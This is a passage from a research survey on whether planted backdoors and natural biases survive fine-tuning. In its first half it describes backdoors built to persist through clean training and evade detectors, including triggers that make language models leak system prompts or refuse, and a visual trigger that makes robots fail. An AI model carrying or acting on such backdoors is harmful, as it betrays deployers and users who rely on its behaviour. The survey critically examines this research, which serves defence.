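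Clean accuracy did not reveal the backdoor here either. The NeuBA model scored 91.9% on SST-2, compared with 92.7% for the clean model, and both scored 93.0% on IMDB.

Whether a trigger survives depends on the pretrained model as well as the task. On the Twitter task, NeuBA had an attack success rate of 27% in BERT but 95% in GPT-Neo, a text-generating model with 1.3 billion parameters. Salman and colleagues also found that architecture made a difference when they compared image networks. A survival rate from one model is therefore weak evidence about another.

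Zhao and colleagues also built variants of the backdoors to evade their own detector, combining three evasion methods with each type of attack, and fine-tuned them on four tasks. All the NeuBA variants ended with a low ASR. Of the POR variants, only those that used one particular method kept a high ASR. Hiding from the detector usually made these backdoors less likely to survive fine-tuning. This is somewhat reassuring for defenders, but an attacker needs only one method that both evades detection and survives.

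### How the user adapts the model

How a model is adapted affects whether a backdoor survives in larger language models, as it did in Salman and colleagues' image networks. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* follows backdoors through two rounds of clean training. The backdoor makes the model answer "sorry, I cannot answer that" to a film-review question that contains the trigger. ASR is the share of triggered prompts that get this response. The first round uses SST-2 examples, as a user might to clean up a suspect model. The second uses mathematics problems and programming tasks.

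The backdoor that the researchers designed to persist had an ASR of 67% after an ordinary full update in the second round. That update also reduced the model's accuracy on film reviews to 81%. When they mixed some clean SST-2 examples into the second round to prevent this forgetting, accuracy was 88% and the ASR was 100%. Freezing part of the model gave 95% accuracy and the same 100% ASR, but the model then solved only 10% of the programming tasks, compared with 46% after the ordinary update.

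These figures come from one 1.5-billion-parameter model, in which the training methods that best preserved what the model already knew also preserved the backdoor. The link may be especially strong here because the attacker optimised the trigger so that learning SST-2 would reinforce it, and the users' protective examples came from SST-2. Protecting a different skill might have reinforced the backdoor less.

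The order of the two rounds made little difference. When training on mathematics and programming came first, the attack success rate was 99% after that round and 98% after the clean-up on SST-2. It was 100% after further training on SST-5, the five-rating version of the task.

#### A trigger that appears in ordinary data

Most planted triggers are patterns that a user's clean data won't contain. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) instead used input length, which is hard to keep out of clean data. Their backdoored language model reveals its system prompt, the deployer's hidden instructions, once the input passes a certain number of tokens (words or pieces of words). They planted this behaviour with programming examples, then fine-tuned the model to sort AGNews articles by topic.

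After fine-tuning on the new task, the model still leaked its system prompt in about 40% of cases. Before that, the leak rate had reached 100% a few tokens past the threshold, so the new task removed more than half of the effect. The model's accuracy on AGNews was 91.6%, practically the same as the 91.7% from a clean starting model.

The AGNews articles probably included many inputs long enough to set off the trigger, each with an ordinary topic label as the correct answer. If so, the model had some accidental training against the backdoor, and the leak partly survived it. The opposing signal may have been weak, however, because classifying a news article is very different from answering a programming question under a system prompt. Wen and colleagues report only this one pair of tasks, so the 40% shows that a length trigger can survive but is weak evidence of how often it would.

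### Backdoors built to persist

The largest differences in survival appear when researchers compare several backdoors under the same fine-tuning, as *Persistent Backdoor Attacks* does with four kinds. The simplest uses a fixed string of rare tokens. For the second, the attacker optimises a trigger to work well at release, without considering later training. The third is made by editing the model's weights directly, and the fourth uses a trigger optimised to persist. The second round of training in these runs included clean SST-2 examples.

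| Model | Backdoor | ASR at release | After clean-up on SST-2 | After mathematics and programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | Fixed rare tokens | 46% | 0% | 0% |
| | Optimised for release | 100% | 4% | 17% |
| | Direct weight edit | 53% | 54% | 52% |
| | Optimised to persist | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | Fixed rare tokens | 87% | 4% | 2% |
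| | Optimised for release | 100% | 77% | 29% |
| | Direct weight edit | 49% | 53% | 55% |
| | Optimised to persist | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The fixed tokens did better in a smaller Qwen model with half a billion parameters, where they kept an ASR of 70% after the clean-up. The backdoor that the attacker optimised to persist ended at 99%.

A high ASR at release doesn't guarantee survival. In the larger Qwen model, two of the backdoors started at 100%, and the clean-up reduced one to 4% but had no effect on the other. The first backdoor's ASR then rose from 4% to 17% during the second round, although nobody had put the trigger back into the data. This is one result and may be noise, but it is a reason not to assume that a backdoor is permanently gone once its trigger stops working.

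The study defines persistence as the final ASR divided by the ASR at release. The weight edits score between 98% and 100% on this measure in these two models, even though they only ever worked on about half of the triggered prompts. High persistence therefore doesn't imply a high ASR, so it is important to know which of the two a paper reports.

#### Robots that fail when a mug is present

Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Inject Once Survive Later*, found a similar contrast in vision-language-action models, which control a robot using camera images and a written instruction. The trigger is an everyday object, such as a blue mug, whose presence makes the robot fail at its task. The researchers planted backdoors in pretrained models, then fine-tuned the models on clean demonstrations, as a buyer of the robot would.

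Their ASR differs from the others in this section. Let $s$ be the backdoored robot's success rate without the trigger and $s_T$ its success rate with the trigger, and let $c$ and $c_T$ be the same two rates for a robot with a clean model. Then

$$\text{ASR} = \min\left(1,\; \left(1 - \frac{s_T}{c_T}\right)\cdot\frac{s}{c}\right).$$

The first factor is high if the backdoored robot does much worse than the clean one when the trigger is present. The second lowers the score if the backdoor has also hurt performance without the trigger. A clean model scores zero by definition. On one group of simulated tasks, the backdoored robot succeeded 95.6% of the time without the trigger and 2.0% with it. The clean robot's rates were 96.9% and 96.2%. The ASR is therefore (1 − 2.0/96.2) × (95.6/96.9), or 96.6%.

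| Model and setting after clean fine-tuning | Backdoor built to persist | Other backdoors |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, simulation | 95.3% | 7.8%, 27.4% and 31.7% |
| π0.5, simulation | 85.9% | 45.2% |
| SpatialVLA, simulation | 91.7% | 39.4% |
| OpenVLA, physical robot arm | 79.8% | 36.6% |

The lowest figure, 7.8%, is for a simple image patch in the style of Gu and colleagues' original attack. The persistent backdoor differs mainly in that Zhou and colleagues placed it in the parts of the model that fine-tuning changes least. The average ASR on OpenVLA was only 10.8% when they put a backdoor in the parts that fine-tuning changes most, and 42.2% when they spread it over the whole model. These results are direct evidence that a backdoor's survival depends on whether the user's training alters the weights that hold the response.

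There is reason to discount the exact figures. The researchers found the stable parts of OpenVLA by measuring how its weights moved during fine-tuning on the same groups of tasks they later used for testing. A real attacker would have to guess which tasks a buyer will choose, although the SpatialVLA result suggests that the method also works on other data.

The formula can also give a failed backdoor a misleading score. In one test with a backdoor in the most changeable parts, the robot succeeded 76.0% of the time without the trigger and 77.5% with it. The trigger did no harm, but the ASR was 15.3% because the robot performed worse overall than the clean one. Some of the low scores for other backdoors may therefore overstate what survived.

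On the physical arm, even the clean robot rarely succeeded. It picked up an object and put it into a box in 18% of attempts, and the backdoored robot did so in 2% when the trigger was present. The attack success rate (ASR) of 88.9% therefore reflects a difference of only 16 percentage points. Three of the four simulated SpatialVLA tasks have the same weakness, because the clean robot succeeded less than 30% of the time. Similar scores in the OpenVLA simulations are much stronger evidence because they reflect differences of more than 80 points.

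#### Which results are typical?

Researchers who propose a persistent backdoor have to show that earlier ones do not persist, and they may tune those earlier methods less carefully than their own. The gap between 95% and 8% could be somewhat smaller if all the methods were tuned equally well. But in independent work by Zhan and colleagues, the ordinary backdoor in software-engineering agents also lost most of its effect.

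Results for backdoors designed to persist show what a capable attacker can achieve, so they are the right ones for estimating the worst case. Simpler backdoors are more informative for comparison with natural biases, because nobody optimises a natural bias to survive adaptation.

### Clean models respond to triggers too

Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned clean BERT models on OLID and SST-5 and measured attack success rates of 31% and 25%. Both rates are higher than the backdoored NeuBA model's 24% on Yelp and 11% on IMDB, so no single cut-off could separate the backdoored models from the clean ones across these tasks. Some of the apparent successes on OLID may be mistakes that the clean model would have made anyway, because it gets 16% of the test items wrong without any trigger.

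A clean model can also have a high ASR without responding to the trigger. Wen and colleagues report an ASR of 25% for a clean model on AGNews, where the attacker wants long articles labelled "World". About a quarter of AGNews articles are world news, and Wen and colleagues' measure counts those correct answers as successes. Counting them hardly matters for the backdoored models, which reached 97% to 100%, but it would matter a great deal if fine-tuning had reduced a backdoor's ASR to 30%.

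Baselines also vary between experiments. Zhao and colleagues report an ASR of 12.1% for a clean model on Yelp in their main comparison and 6.3% in a later one, perhaps because the triggers or training runs differed. The choice of baseline doesn't change the conclusion for a POR backdoor with an ASR of 80% or more, but NeuBA's ASR of 23.8% exceeds the first baseline by about 12 points and the second by about 18.

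## Does a bias that nobody planted survive as well?

Natural biases can survive adaptation too. Salman and colleagues found that several carried over in image classifiers, under both fixed-feature transfer and full-network fine-tuning. Results for language models are more mixed. An early test found that reducing a model's social biases before fine-tuning made little difference afterwards, but work from 2025 and 2026 traces several kinds of bias to pretraining.

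### Dogs that appear with people

MS-COCO is a collection of photographs of everyday scenes, many containing several kinds of object. Salman and colleagues selected pictures of dogs and cats from it to build a source dataset in which a person's presence suggests that the animal is a dog. They trained one ResNet-18 on this dataset to tell dogs from cats, and a second on pictures without people. They then adapted the biased model using 485 pictures of cats and 485 of dogs, none of which included a person.

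The adapted model was still highly sensitive to people, whether the earlier layers were frozen or free to change. If a model treats people as evidence of a dog, it should do better on dogs and worse on cats when someone is in the picture. Salman and colleagues plot the change in performance but give no numbers for either animal, so their results show that the bias survived in both cases, but not how many errors it caused.

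The linear argument predicts this, because the target pictures contained no people. The target task also had the same two labels as the source task, so features that separated dogs from cats in the source data were useful again, including any that people also activate. Most users adapt a model to new classes, so this experiment is unusually favourable to inheritance.

#### The source counts don't match the description

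The text of the paper describes a biased dataset in which dogs always appear with people and cats never do. The counts that Salman and colleagues list in their appendix are different:

| Source dataset | Cats with people | Cats without people | Dogs with people | Dogs without people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 100 |
| Biased | 1,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 |

The table's biased row has 1,000 cats with people and 1,000 dogs without. It is identical to the row for the biased face dataset in the CelebA experiment, so it may be a copying error. According to the text, every source picture with a person in it showed a dog, but according to the table only four in five did.

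The unbiased row is also odd, because it has ten times as many cats as dogs. The figure of 100 dogs may be a misprint for 1,000. If it is correct, the comparison model learned from 1,100 pictures instead of 10,000 and probably tended to answer "cat" for every picture. Comparing each model's results on pictures with and without people corrects for much of that tendency, but not for every effect of such a small training set.

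These discrepancies give little reason to doubt that the bias carried over, but they make it impossible to judge from the experiment how strong a natural correlation must be to survive.

Salman and colleagues strengthened the bias in MS-COCO by selecting pictures, as they did in the CelebA experiment. The result shows that a model can inherit reliance on an ordinary feature such as a person, but not that a model trained on MS-COCO as published would pass on the same bias. Their ImageNet experiments support that stronger kind of claim because they used biases already in the dataset.

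### Fences, tennis balls and hats

For these experiments, Salman and colleagues trained a classifier on unaltered ImageNet. They looked for visual features that were associated with one ImageNet class and easy to paste onto other pictures. To check that the classifier responded to a feature, they pasted it onto all the ImageNet images and recorded how the distribution of predicted classes shifted. A chain-like mesh pushed predictions towards "chainlink fence", a round yellow shape towards "tennis ball", and a hat towards "cowboy hat".

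They then adapted the classifier to other datasets, pasted the same patterns onto the test images, and looked at the distribution of predictions again. They report a skewed distribution in these cases:

| Pattern | Target datasets where the bias appeared |
|---|---|
| Chain-like mesh | CIFAR-10, Birdsnap (bird species), Oxford 102 Flowers, Food-101 (dishes), SUN397 (scenes) |
| Round yellow shape | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of object), FGVC Aircraft (aircraft models), Birdsnap, SUN397 |
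| Hat | CIFAR-10 |

CIFAR-10 has no fence class, but with the mesh on every test image, the adapted model's predictions skewed towards one of the ten classes. This happened both with frozen features and after full fine-tuning. Like the yellow square, the mesh probably activates source features that the new last layer relies on.

#### What the comparison with an unpretrained model rules out

The mesh hides part of the object in each small picture, but that alone cannot produce the skew. Salman and colleagues trained another model from scratch on CIFAR-10 and tested it on the same images, with the same mesh, as the pretrained model. The new model's predictions remained almost evenly spread over the ten classes.

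But an even spread of predictions doesn't mean that the predictions are correct. The CIFAR-10 test set has 1,000 images per class, and a model that got half of the images wrong could still predict each class about 1,000 times if its mistakes were spread evenly. Salman and colleagues describe the models trained from scratch as unaffected by the patterns, but the distributions only show that the patterns didn't skew those models' predictions towards particular classes. For the same reason, the skew isn't directly comparable with the ASR in their yellow-square experiments, which counts errors.

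Another explanation, harder to rule out, is that pretrained models might be more easily disturbed by unfamiliar patterns in general, whether or not those patterns went with a class in the source data. Zhang, Sang and colleagues (2023), in *ImageNet Pre-training Also Transfers Non-robustness*, found that fine-tuned models inherit a general weakness from ImageNet pretraining, namely vulnerability to small image changes that an attacker computes to cause errors. The mesh's effect could come from a similar weakness.

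One way to test whether the fence photographs caused the skew would be to remove them from ImageNet, pretrain again and see whether the skew disappeared. Another would be to paste on a pattern of similar size that isn't associated with any ImageNet class. Salman and colleagues report neither test for these biases, so the cause remains uncertain.

#### How far the result extends

Salman and colleagues show results for 11 of the 33 possible combinations of the paper's three patterns and eleven target datasets. They don't say whether they tried the others. The experiments therefore show that biases in an ordinary, widely used dataset can survive adaptation, but not how often this happens.

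They also chose patterns that were easy to paste. Many plausible biases, such as reliance on a landscape or a camera angle, are much harder to add to a picture without changing everything else. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, 2023) describes a large-scale search for spurious features in ImageNet classifiers, which found that a harmful spurious feature alone was enough to trigger a prediction of the associated class. This is good evidence that source models contain many more natural biases than the three above, although it doesn't show how many survive adaptation.

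A pasted mesh may also not look much like a real fence. The MS-COCO experiment avoids this problem because its test pictures are real photographs of people with animals, but its source dataset was selected. The mesh experiment used an unselected source dataset, so the two experiments complement each other.

Both results also come from ResNet-18, the small network in which the yellow-square backdoor survived full fine-tuning best. Salman and colleagues did not repeat the natural-bias experiments on other architectures, where natural biases might also survive less well.

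### Unequal accuracy on brain scans

In an independent study of medical images, *Transfer Learning Can Introduce Bias*, Salmani and Lewis (2024) tested for a different kind of failure, in which pretraining makes a model less accurate for some groups of patients than for others. They took VGG16, a 16-layer image network pretrained on ImageNet, and followed an earlier, well-cited procedure to retrain its last three layers to recognise Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. Retraining only these layers makes their method close to fixed-feature transfer.

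The dataset had 32 images from each of 200 people, half of whom had the disease. For comparison, Salmani and Lewis trained the same architecture and a smaller one from scratch. They measured bias as the difference in accuracy between the best and worst groups, averaged over ten training runs.

| Model | Overall accuracy | Gap between the sexes | Gap between best and worst age groups |
|---|---|---|---|
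| VGG16 pretrained on ImageNet | 92.3% | 0.95 points | 5.25 points |
| VGG16 trained from scratch | 91.7% | 0.34 points | 0.99 points |
| Smaller network trained from scratch | 91.8% | 0.40 points | 1.35 points |

Overall accuracy is nearly the same in all three models, so nobody would have noticed the age gap from it. The gap between the sexes is much less striking. It is below the 3 points that Salmani and Lewis treat as noteworthy, and it is 2.4 to 2.8 times the gap in the other models, not "at least three times" as they conclude. The age gap is about four to five times as large.

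They report a p-value of 0.0009, but they tested only whether randomness in training could explain the result. All ten runs used the same 200 people. After they excluded age groups with one person or none, six groups remained, averaging about 32 people each. In a group of that size, one person whose scans the model always gets wrong lowers accuracy by about 3 points. A few unusual patients could therefore produce much of the age gap in every run. Scans from different patients would be a better test than more training runs.

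The comparison also varies both pretraining and layer freezing. Most of the pretrained model's layers stayed fixed, while every layer of the models trained from scratch was trained on the scans. Freezing could be the main cause of the gap, in which case full fine-tuning might close it. Salmani and Lewis did not test a fully fine-tuned version.

Even if the gap is real, it isn't clearly an inherited bias. The ImageNet model had no known tendency to diagnose one age group less accurately, and Salmani and Lewis argue that transfer introduced a new bias instead of preserving an old one. ImageNet features might represent some patients' scans poorly. Salmani's thesis, *Bias and fairness in transfer learning*, also reports larger gaps with transfer in a second application, across analyses that cover sex, age and race. These results are a reason to check accuracy by group after adaptation, but they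 are weak evidence that a specific source bias survives.

### Language models and vision-language encoders

A foundation model is a large pretrained model that many developers adapt to different uses. Researchers have studied natural bias in these models mainly by looking at stereotypes and preferences. They often compare intrinsic bias, which they measure in the pretrained model, with extrinsic bias, which appears in the output on a particular task.

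#### The case against inheritance

Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, tested what they call the bias transfer hypothesis, which holds that social biases learned in pretraining become harmful behaviour after fine-tuning. They reduced the intrinsic bias of pretrained language models through controlled interventions, fine-tuned the models for two classification tasks, and measured discrimination in the resulting classifiers. These interventions did little to reduce the classifiers' discrimination.

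This is strong evidence against a simple version of the hypothesis, in which a given amount of bias in the source model produces a similar amount in the adapted one. The literature review in *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes related null results from other researchers, who found a weak correlation between intrinsic and extrinsic fairness measures for language models and no consistent correlation for fine-tuned vision-language encoders, which represent images and text in a common form. It also cites a study in which political leanings from the pretraining data did affect later tasks.

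The null results are compatible with the MS-COCO experiment, where the target pictures contained no people and so nothing in them contradicted the bias. Datasets of text about people usually do mention the groups that a stereotype concerns, so the model can relearn its response to those groups during fine-tuning. Its behaviour would then depend mostly on the target labels, which may contain stereotypes of their own. Wang and Russakovsky similarly report that fairly small changes to the fine-tuning data corrected an inherited bias in image models.

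Some measures of intrinsic bias may also miss the response that matters for the task. An intervention could then improve a model's score without changing the relevant behaviour. This would make the null results less reassuring, because the source model might still be passing on a bias that the measure doesn't capture.

#### Adaptation that changes no weights

Evidence for inheritance is stronger when users don't retrain the model. *Bias after Prompting* (2025), from researchers at Apple, studies language models that users adapt through instructions and examples in the prompt. The models' intrinsic bias correlated closely with their bias after prompting, at 0.94 or above for gender when models worked out whom a pronoun referred to. In question answering, the correlation was at least 0.98 for age and 0.69 for religion. Varying the number and content of the examples left the correlations at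 0.90 or above.

High correlations are unsurprising because prompting leaves every weight unchanged. They also don't measure how much of the bias remains, since the correlation would still be perfect if prompting halved every bias. The results are still evidence against generalizing from the null results for fine-tuning to the claim that pretrained biases disappear in use.

*Biases Propagate* extends this to vision-language encoders used for image search without further training, and reports that their intrinsic biases carry over to the search results. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025) compares 131 models trained with CLIP, a method that teaches a network to match images with captions. The pretraining data predicted how biased the encoders were, and encoders trained on datasets that had been filtered to improve performance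 tended to be more biased.

In that analysis, the correlations between bias and performance on later tasks ranged from 0.3 to 0.8. They suggest that a user who picks the best-performing source model may tend to pick a more biased one, but they don't show that the biases reappeared in the later tasks.

#### Fine-tuned language models

Swapping the fine-tuning data between two source models is a good way to separate the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) does this with two families of language model, OLMo and T5, and two sets of instructions with example answers. Despite its title, the paper is about biases that nobody planted on purpose. They are cognitive biases, systematic errors of judgement like those psychologists study in people.

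Models with the same pretraining resembled each other more than models with the same instruction data did. OLMo and T5 had shown opposite directions of bias after their usual fine-tuning, and most of the models kept their original direction when fine-tuned on the other's instruction data. This is fairly direct evidence of inheritance. However, OLMo and T5 differ in both architecture and pretraining data, so we can't attribute the biases to the pretraining data alone.

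*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) finds a similar effect in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Developers often build them by fine-tuning an existing language model on human preferences. The researchers had reward models score every token in their vocabulary as a response to a prompt, then analysed which kinds of words scored high and low. The scores differed systematically between published reward models built on Meta's Llama models and those built on Google's Gemma models.

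Published models also differ in their fine-tuning data, which could have caused the pattern. The researchers therefore trained their own reward models from different base models, controlling the source and amount of data, and the differences appeared again. The original Llama and Gemma models already showed the same pattern in the probabilities they assigned to words. Because the pattern appears both before fine-tuning and after controlled fine-tuning, inheritance is a much more plausible explanation than a coincidence of training data.

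Fine-tuning can also add biases. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) compares a pretrained version of Olmo-3-7B with the version after supervised fine-tuning. The pretrained model was biased on 17.8% of the prompts and the fine-tuned model on 35.8%. If both figures cover the same prompts, at least half of the fine-tuned model's biases did not meet the threshold for a bias before fine-tuning.

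The researchers also gave each bias a depth score, which is higher if the model keeps preferring the same answer when they reframe the prompt. Deeper biases in the fine-tuned model were more likely to favour the answer the pretrained model already preferred, while shallower ones more often reflected changes during fine-tuning. A developer who sees a preference disappear when the prompt is reframed therefore has some reason to look at the fine-tuning data first.

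Agreement between the pretrained and fine-tuned models does not prove inheritance, because the fine-tuning data may teach a preference that pretraining had already taught. The researchers searched that data for examples that could explain particular biased answers. In the few cases they could trace, they found such an example even when the two models gave the same answer. Finding out which stage was responsible would require removing the example, repeating the fine-tuning and checking whether the preference remained.

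## How alike are the two, and does the same remedy remove both?

A user who suspects an inherited behaviour can try to remove it by fine-tuning on a de-biased target dataset, built so that the suspect feature doesn't predict the label. In Salman and colleagues' experiments, full-network fine-tuning on such a dataset removed the response to a planted yellow square but left a gender bias in place. This may mean that planted backdoors and natural biases are not alike, but the two experiments also differ in several other ways, any of which could explain the result.

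### Spreading the yellow square across the classes

To de-bias the target data, Salman and colleagues added the yellow square to target training images at random, so that it appeared uniformly across the classes. This removed the effect of the backdoor with full-network fine-tuning, but did not fully remove it with fixed-feature transfer. The paper again plots the results as bars without printed values, so we can't tell how much of the effect remained with fixed-feature transfer.

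The linear theory predicts this pattern, because a new last layer can't ignore the square if the features it needs also respond to it.

The test requires the user to know exactly what the trigger looks like, which a real user rarely would. The result therefore shows that fine-tuning can erase a planted response, but not that users can remove a backdoor they haven't found.

### Gender and age in photographs of faces

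To study a natural bias, Salman and colleagues used the CelebA faces. They trained two source models to tell old faces from young ones, one on a biased selection and the other on a balanced selection. They then adapted both models to the same task on new photographs, using three mixes of men and women.

| Dataset | Young men | Young women | Old men | Old women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased source | 1,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 |
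| Balanced source | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Target, all women | 0 | 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Target, 80% women | 1,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Target, half women | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 |

In every target mix, half the people of each gender present are old, so gender doesn't predict age. But the all-women mix has no men, so nothing in it contradicts the source model's association between men and old age. The half-women mix is the closest equivalent of the yellow-square test.

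The bias persisted in all three mixes, under both fixed-feature transfer and full-network fine-tuning. The model from the biased source was always more sensitive to gender than the model from the balanced source, though changing the mix changed whether the adapted model was more sensitive to the presence of men or of women.

The paper is inconsistent about which mix the last panel of its CelebA chart shows. The main text and the caption describe it as the half-women mix, but according to the appendix, the main paper shows the all-women and 80%-women mixes. The conclusion doesn't depend on which description is right, because the appendix also plots all three mixes for both modes of adaptation. But the panel is not reliable evidence of how much bias remains after training on equal numbers of men and women.

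### Why the square might go and the gender bias stay

The face experiment used the same task for source and target. The source features already separated old faces from young ones well, so they needed less change during fine-tuning. The yellow-square experiments used ImageNet's classes for the source and different classes for the target.

Gender is also harder to separate from the task than a yellow square is. A network can stop responding to the square without losing anything useful, but baldness is a cue for both being male and being old, so a network that ignored it would probably get worse at judging age.

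Fine-tuning may also have had too few errors left to learn from. Suppose the weights in the worked example had reached (−10, 2), where the second weight applies to the suspect feature. The model would then classify all four balanced examples correctly, giving each correct label a probability above 99.9%. The gradient on the second weight would be about 0.0003, compared with 0.68 at the weights (−1, 2), so further training would barely change that weight. The suspect feature would still add 2 to the score when present, so a harder test input whose other features contribute −1 would get the wrong label. Salman and colleagues trained for 20 passes in batches of 1,024, which is only about 200 steps on 10,000 photographs.

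None of these explanations depends on whether anyone planted the response, so a backdoor with a diffuse trigger, planted in a model for the same task, might also survive a balanced target dataset.

### Small changes to the target data

Wang and Russakovsky are more optimistic about removing natural biases. They pretrained a ResNet-50 to tell men from women in CelebA, which gave it strong gender features. As controls, they pretrained three others to recognise hats, fringes and chubby faces. They then fine-tuned every layer of each model on 1,024 images for each of 11 other attributes, such as blond hair or bags under the eyes.

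They measure bias as the false positive rate for women minus the rate for men. The false positive rate is the share of images without an attribute that the model labels as having it. On seven of the 11 attributes, the gender model was no more biased than the controls. On the other four (earrings, brown hair, blond hair and eye bags), it was more biased than all three controls.

Inheritance was more likely when the attribute was strongly correlated with gender in the target data and when the network learned gender more easily than the attribute. More target images reduced inheritance. The gender model and the control reached about the same bias at around 512 images for earrings and around 4,096 for eye bags. These thresholds are rough, because inheritance still appeared at 1,024 images in the first comparison, which fits poorly with the earrings figure.

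To test a remedy, they built an eye-bags dataset in which women were 20% of the people with eye bags, and fine-tuned MoCo, a source model pretrained without labels. They then raised women's share in the target data while leaving the test data at 20%. One version used additional images, and the other only reweighted existing ones. The table also gives the AUC, the probability that the model scores a random image with eye bags above a random one without.

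| Women's share of people with eye bags | Additional images: AUC | Difference in false positive rates | Reweighting: AUC | Difference in false positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.88 | −0.46 | 0.892 | −0.45 |
| 30% | 0.88 | −0.27 | 0.886 | −0.34 |
| 40% | 0.85 | −0.05 | 0.86 | −0.17 |

At 20%, men without eye bags were much more likely than women without them to get a false positive. Adding images to reach 40% removed about 90% of that gap and lowered AUC by 0.03. Reweighting removed about 60%.

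Such small changes might work partly because women with eye bags are counterexamples to the bias, and moving from 20% to 40% doubles their number. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (2024) describes earlier work in which pretrained language models generalised better from a few counterexamples to a spurious correlation. However, Wang and Russakovsky needed larger changes when they had only 128 target images.

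The experiment doesn't show how much *inherited* bias the remedy removed. The original target data also linked eye bags to men, so some of the initial gap came from fine-tuning. *LEVI* (2024) shows in a linear model that spurious features from pretraining and from the target data can affect the adapted model together. Correcting the target data removes one source of the bias and also trains the model against the bias it inherited, and the eye-bags figures combine these two effects. The convergence between the gender model and the control is clearer evidence that fine-tuning can overwrite an inherited bias.

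Wang and Russakovsky also tested underrepresentation, using source models that had seen only one of two subcategories of a class. The missing subcategory made up 10% of the positive examples in the target data. Raising that share to 30% was enough to match a source model pretrained on that subcategory in six of 12 cases with 128 images, and in eight of 12 with 1,024.

### Freezing does not explain the whole disagreement

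Wang and Russakovsky think Salman and colleagues reached a different conclusion because Salman's team froze layers. That explains the yellow-square results, where the same de-biased data worked only when all the layers could change, but not the face results, because the gender bias also survived full-network fine-tuning on the half-women mix. That mix had about ten times as many images as the eye-bags dataset, which should have made the bias easier to overwrite.

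The two papers also use different standards for success. Wang and Russakovsky look for a large reduction in bias with little loss of accuracy, while Salman and colleagues test whether a model adapted from the biased source is still more sensitive to gender than one adapted from the balanced source. Both conclusions could be true of the same model if fine-tuning removes most of a bias but leaves a detectable amount.

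The rest of the gap may come from the training details. Wang and Russakovsky searched for the best learning rate and weight decay for their fine-tuning tasks and used a ResNet-50. The face experiment used fixed settings and a ResNet-18, the network in which the yellow-square backdoor best survived full fine-tuning.

### Changing language models before and after pretraining

Steed and colleagues intervened on both the pretrained model and the target data. They used RoBERTa, a language model, for two tasks. One was to predict a person's occupation, out of 28, from an online biography, using over 400,000 biographies with the pronouns removed. The other was to detect toxic comments among just under 130,000 from Wikipedia's discussion pages.

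For occupations, they divided the share of she/her biographies that the model classified correctly by the same share for he/him biographies. For toxicity, they compared the false positive rate on comments mentioning a group, such as gay or Jewish people, with the overall rate. The formula they print for toxicity describes missed toxic comments instead, probably by mistake.

#### Changing the source model

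Before fine-tuning, an algorithm removed a gender-related component from the model's word representations to reduce bias. No matter how strongly it was applied, the fine-tuned model was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon when the biography used he/him pronouns as when it used she/her.

A regression suggested that the target data had more influence than the source model. A 10% rise in the share of she/her biographies in an occupation was associated with a 6.5% rise in the ratio of correct classifications. Reducing the source model's bias by about as much as the algorithm did for nurses was associated with a change of only 0.5% in that ratio. Models with no pretraining also had nearly the same pattern of bias across occupations as the pretrained one (correlation 0.93). Most of the occupation bias therefore seems to come from the biographies, and there was little inherited bias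 for the algorithm to prevent.

An earlier paper, *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020), reports more success. It describes training a language model to be less biased on one or more tasks, replacing the classification layer, and then fine-tuning the model on a new task without further precautions. This reduced bias in the final classifiers across four tasks, which also included toxicity and occupation. The intervention is a round of training that can change the whole network, whereas the algorithm Steed and colleagues used edits only word representations. Their negative result therefore shouldn't be generalised to every way of changing a source model.

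#### Changing the target data

Steed and colleagues also balanced the he/him and she/her biographies within each occupation. The pattern of bias across occupations hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.94 before and after. For toxicity, they removed every comment that mentioned one of the groups. The pretrained model's pattern of bias again changed little, with a correlation of 0.93, but the correlation fell to 0.09 for models without pretraining.

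The toxicity result is good evidence of an inherited natural bias. The fine-tuned model classified the single word "gay" as toxic, and Steed and colleagues suspect that RoBERTa learned from its pretraining text how often people use words like this as insults.

As with the prompting results, high correlations don't mean that the bias stayed the same size. In the data with mentions removed, a 10% decrease in mentions of a group went with a 7.2% decrease in the pretrained model's false positive rate, so the bias changed at least somewhat.

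#### How far this conflicts with the image results

Both papers conclude that the target data deserve more attention than the source model. They conflict over whether rebalancing the target data helps, but the toxicity experiment doesn't really test that. Removing every mention of a group removes the suspect feature from the target data, which leaves fine-tuning with no examples to correct the inherited response. The linear argument predicts that the response will survive in this case, as it did when Salman and colleagues used pictures of dogs and cats without people. A better remedy would be to add harmless comments that mention these groups.

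The occupation experiment conflicts more directly, because balancing the biographies should have helped but did not remove the bias. The biographies contained no pronouns, so the model could only pick up gender from indirect cues. Balancing the numbers of male and female surgeons doesn't change how people write about each. In the face photographs, the gender cues stay visible, and the new examples contradict the bias directly. The occupation bias also appeared without pretraining, so the failure to remove it is weak evidence about inherited behaviours.

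### Later evidence on retraining every layer

Later research has tested parts of this question more often than it has repeated the original experiments. The review *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (June 2026) still names Salman and colleagues as the exception in a field that has mostly studied bias transfer in language. The review omits Wang and Russakovsky, but it suggests that few researchers have followed up the vision results.

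Full fine-tuning doesn't remove a bias that the target data support. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) follows one attention head, a component that selects which parts of an image to combine, in a chest X-ray model. The head responds to text annotations in the corner of the image. Its behaviour was spurious on 61.5% of images before full fine-tuning and 62.5% afterwards, and 121 of the 123 images affected before were still affected. The annotations correlated with how common disease was at each institution, so they were useful for the target task and nothing in training discouraged the response. These figures describe the behaviour of one head, not the model's diagnoses.

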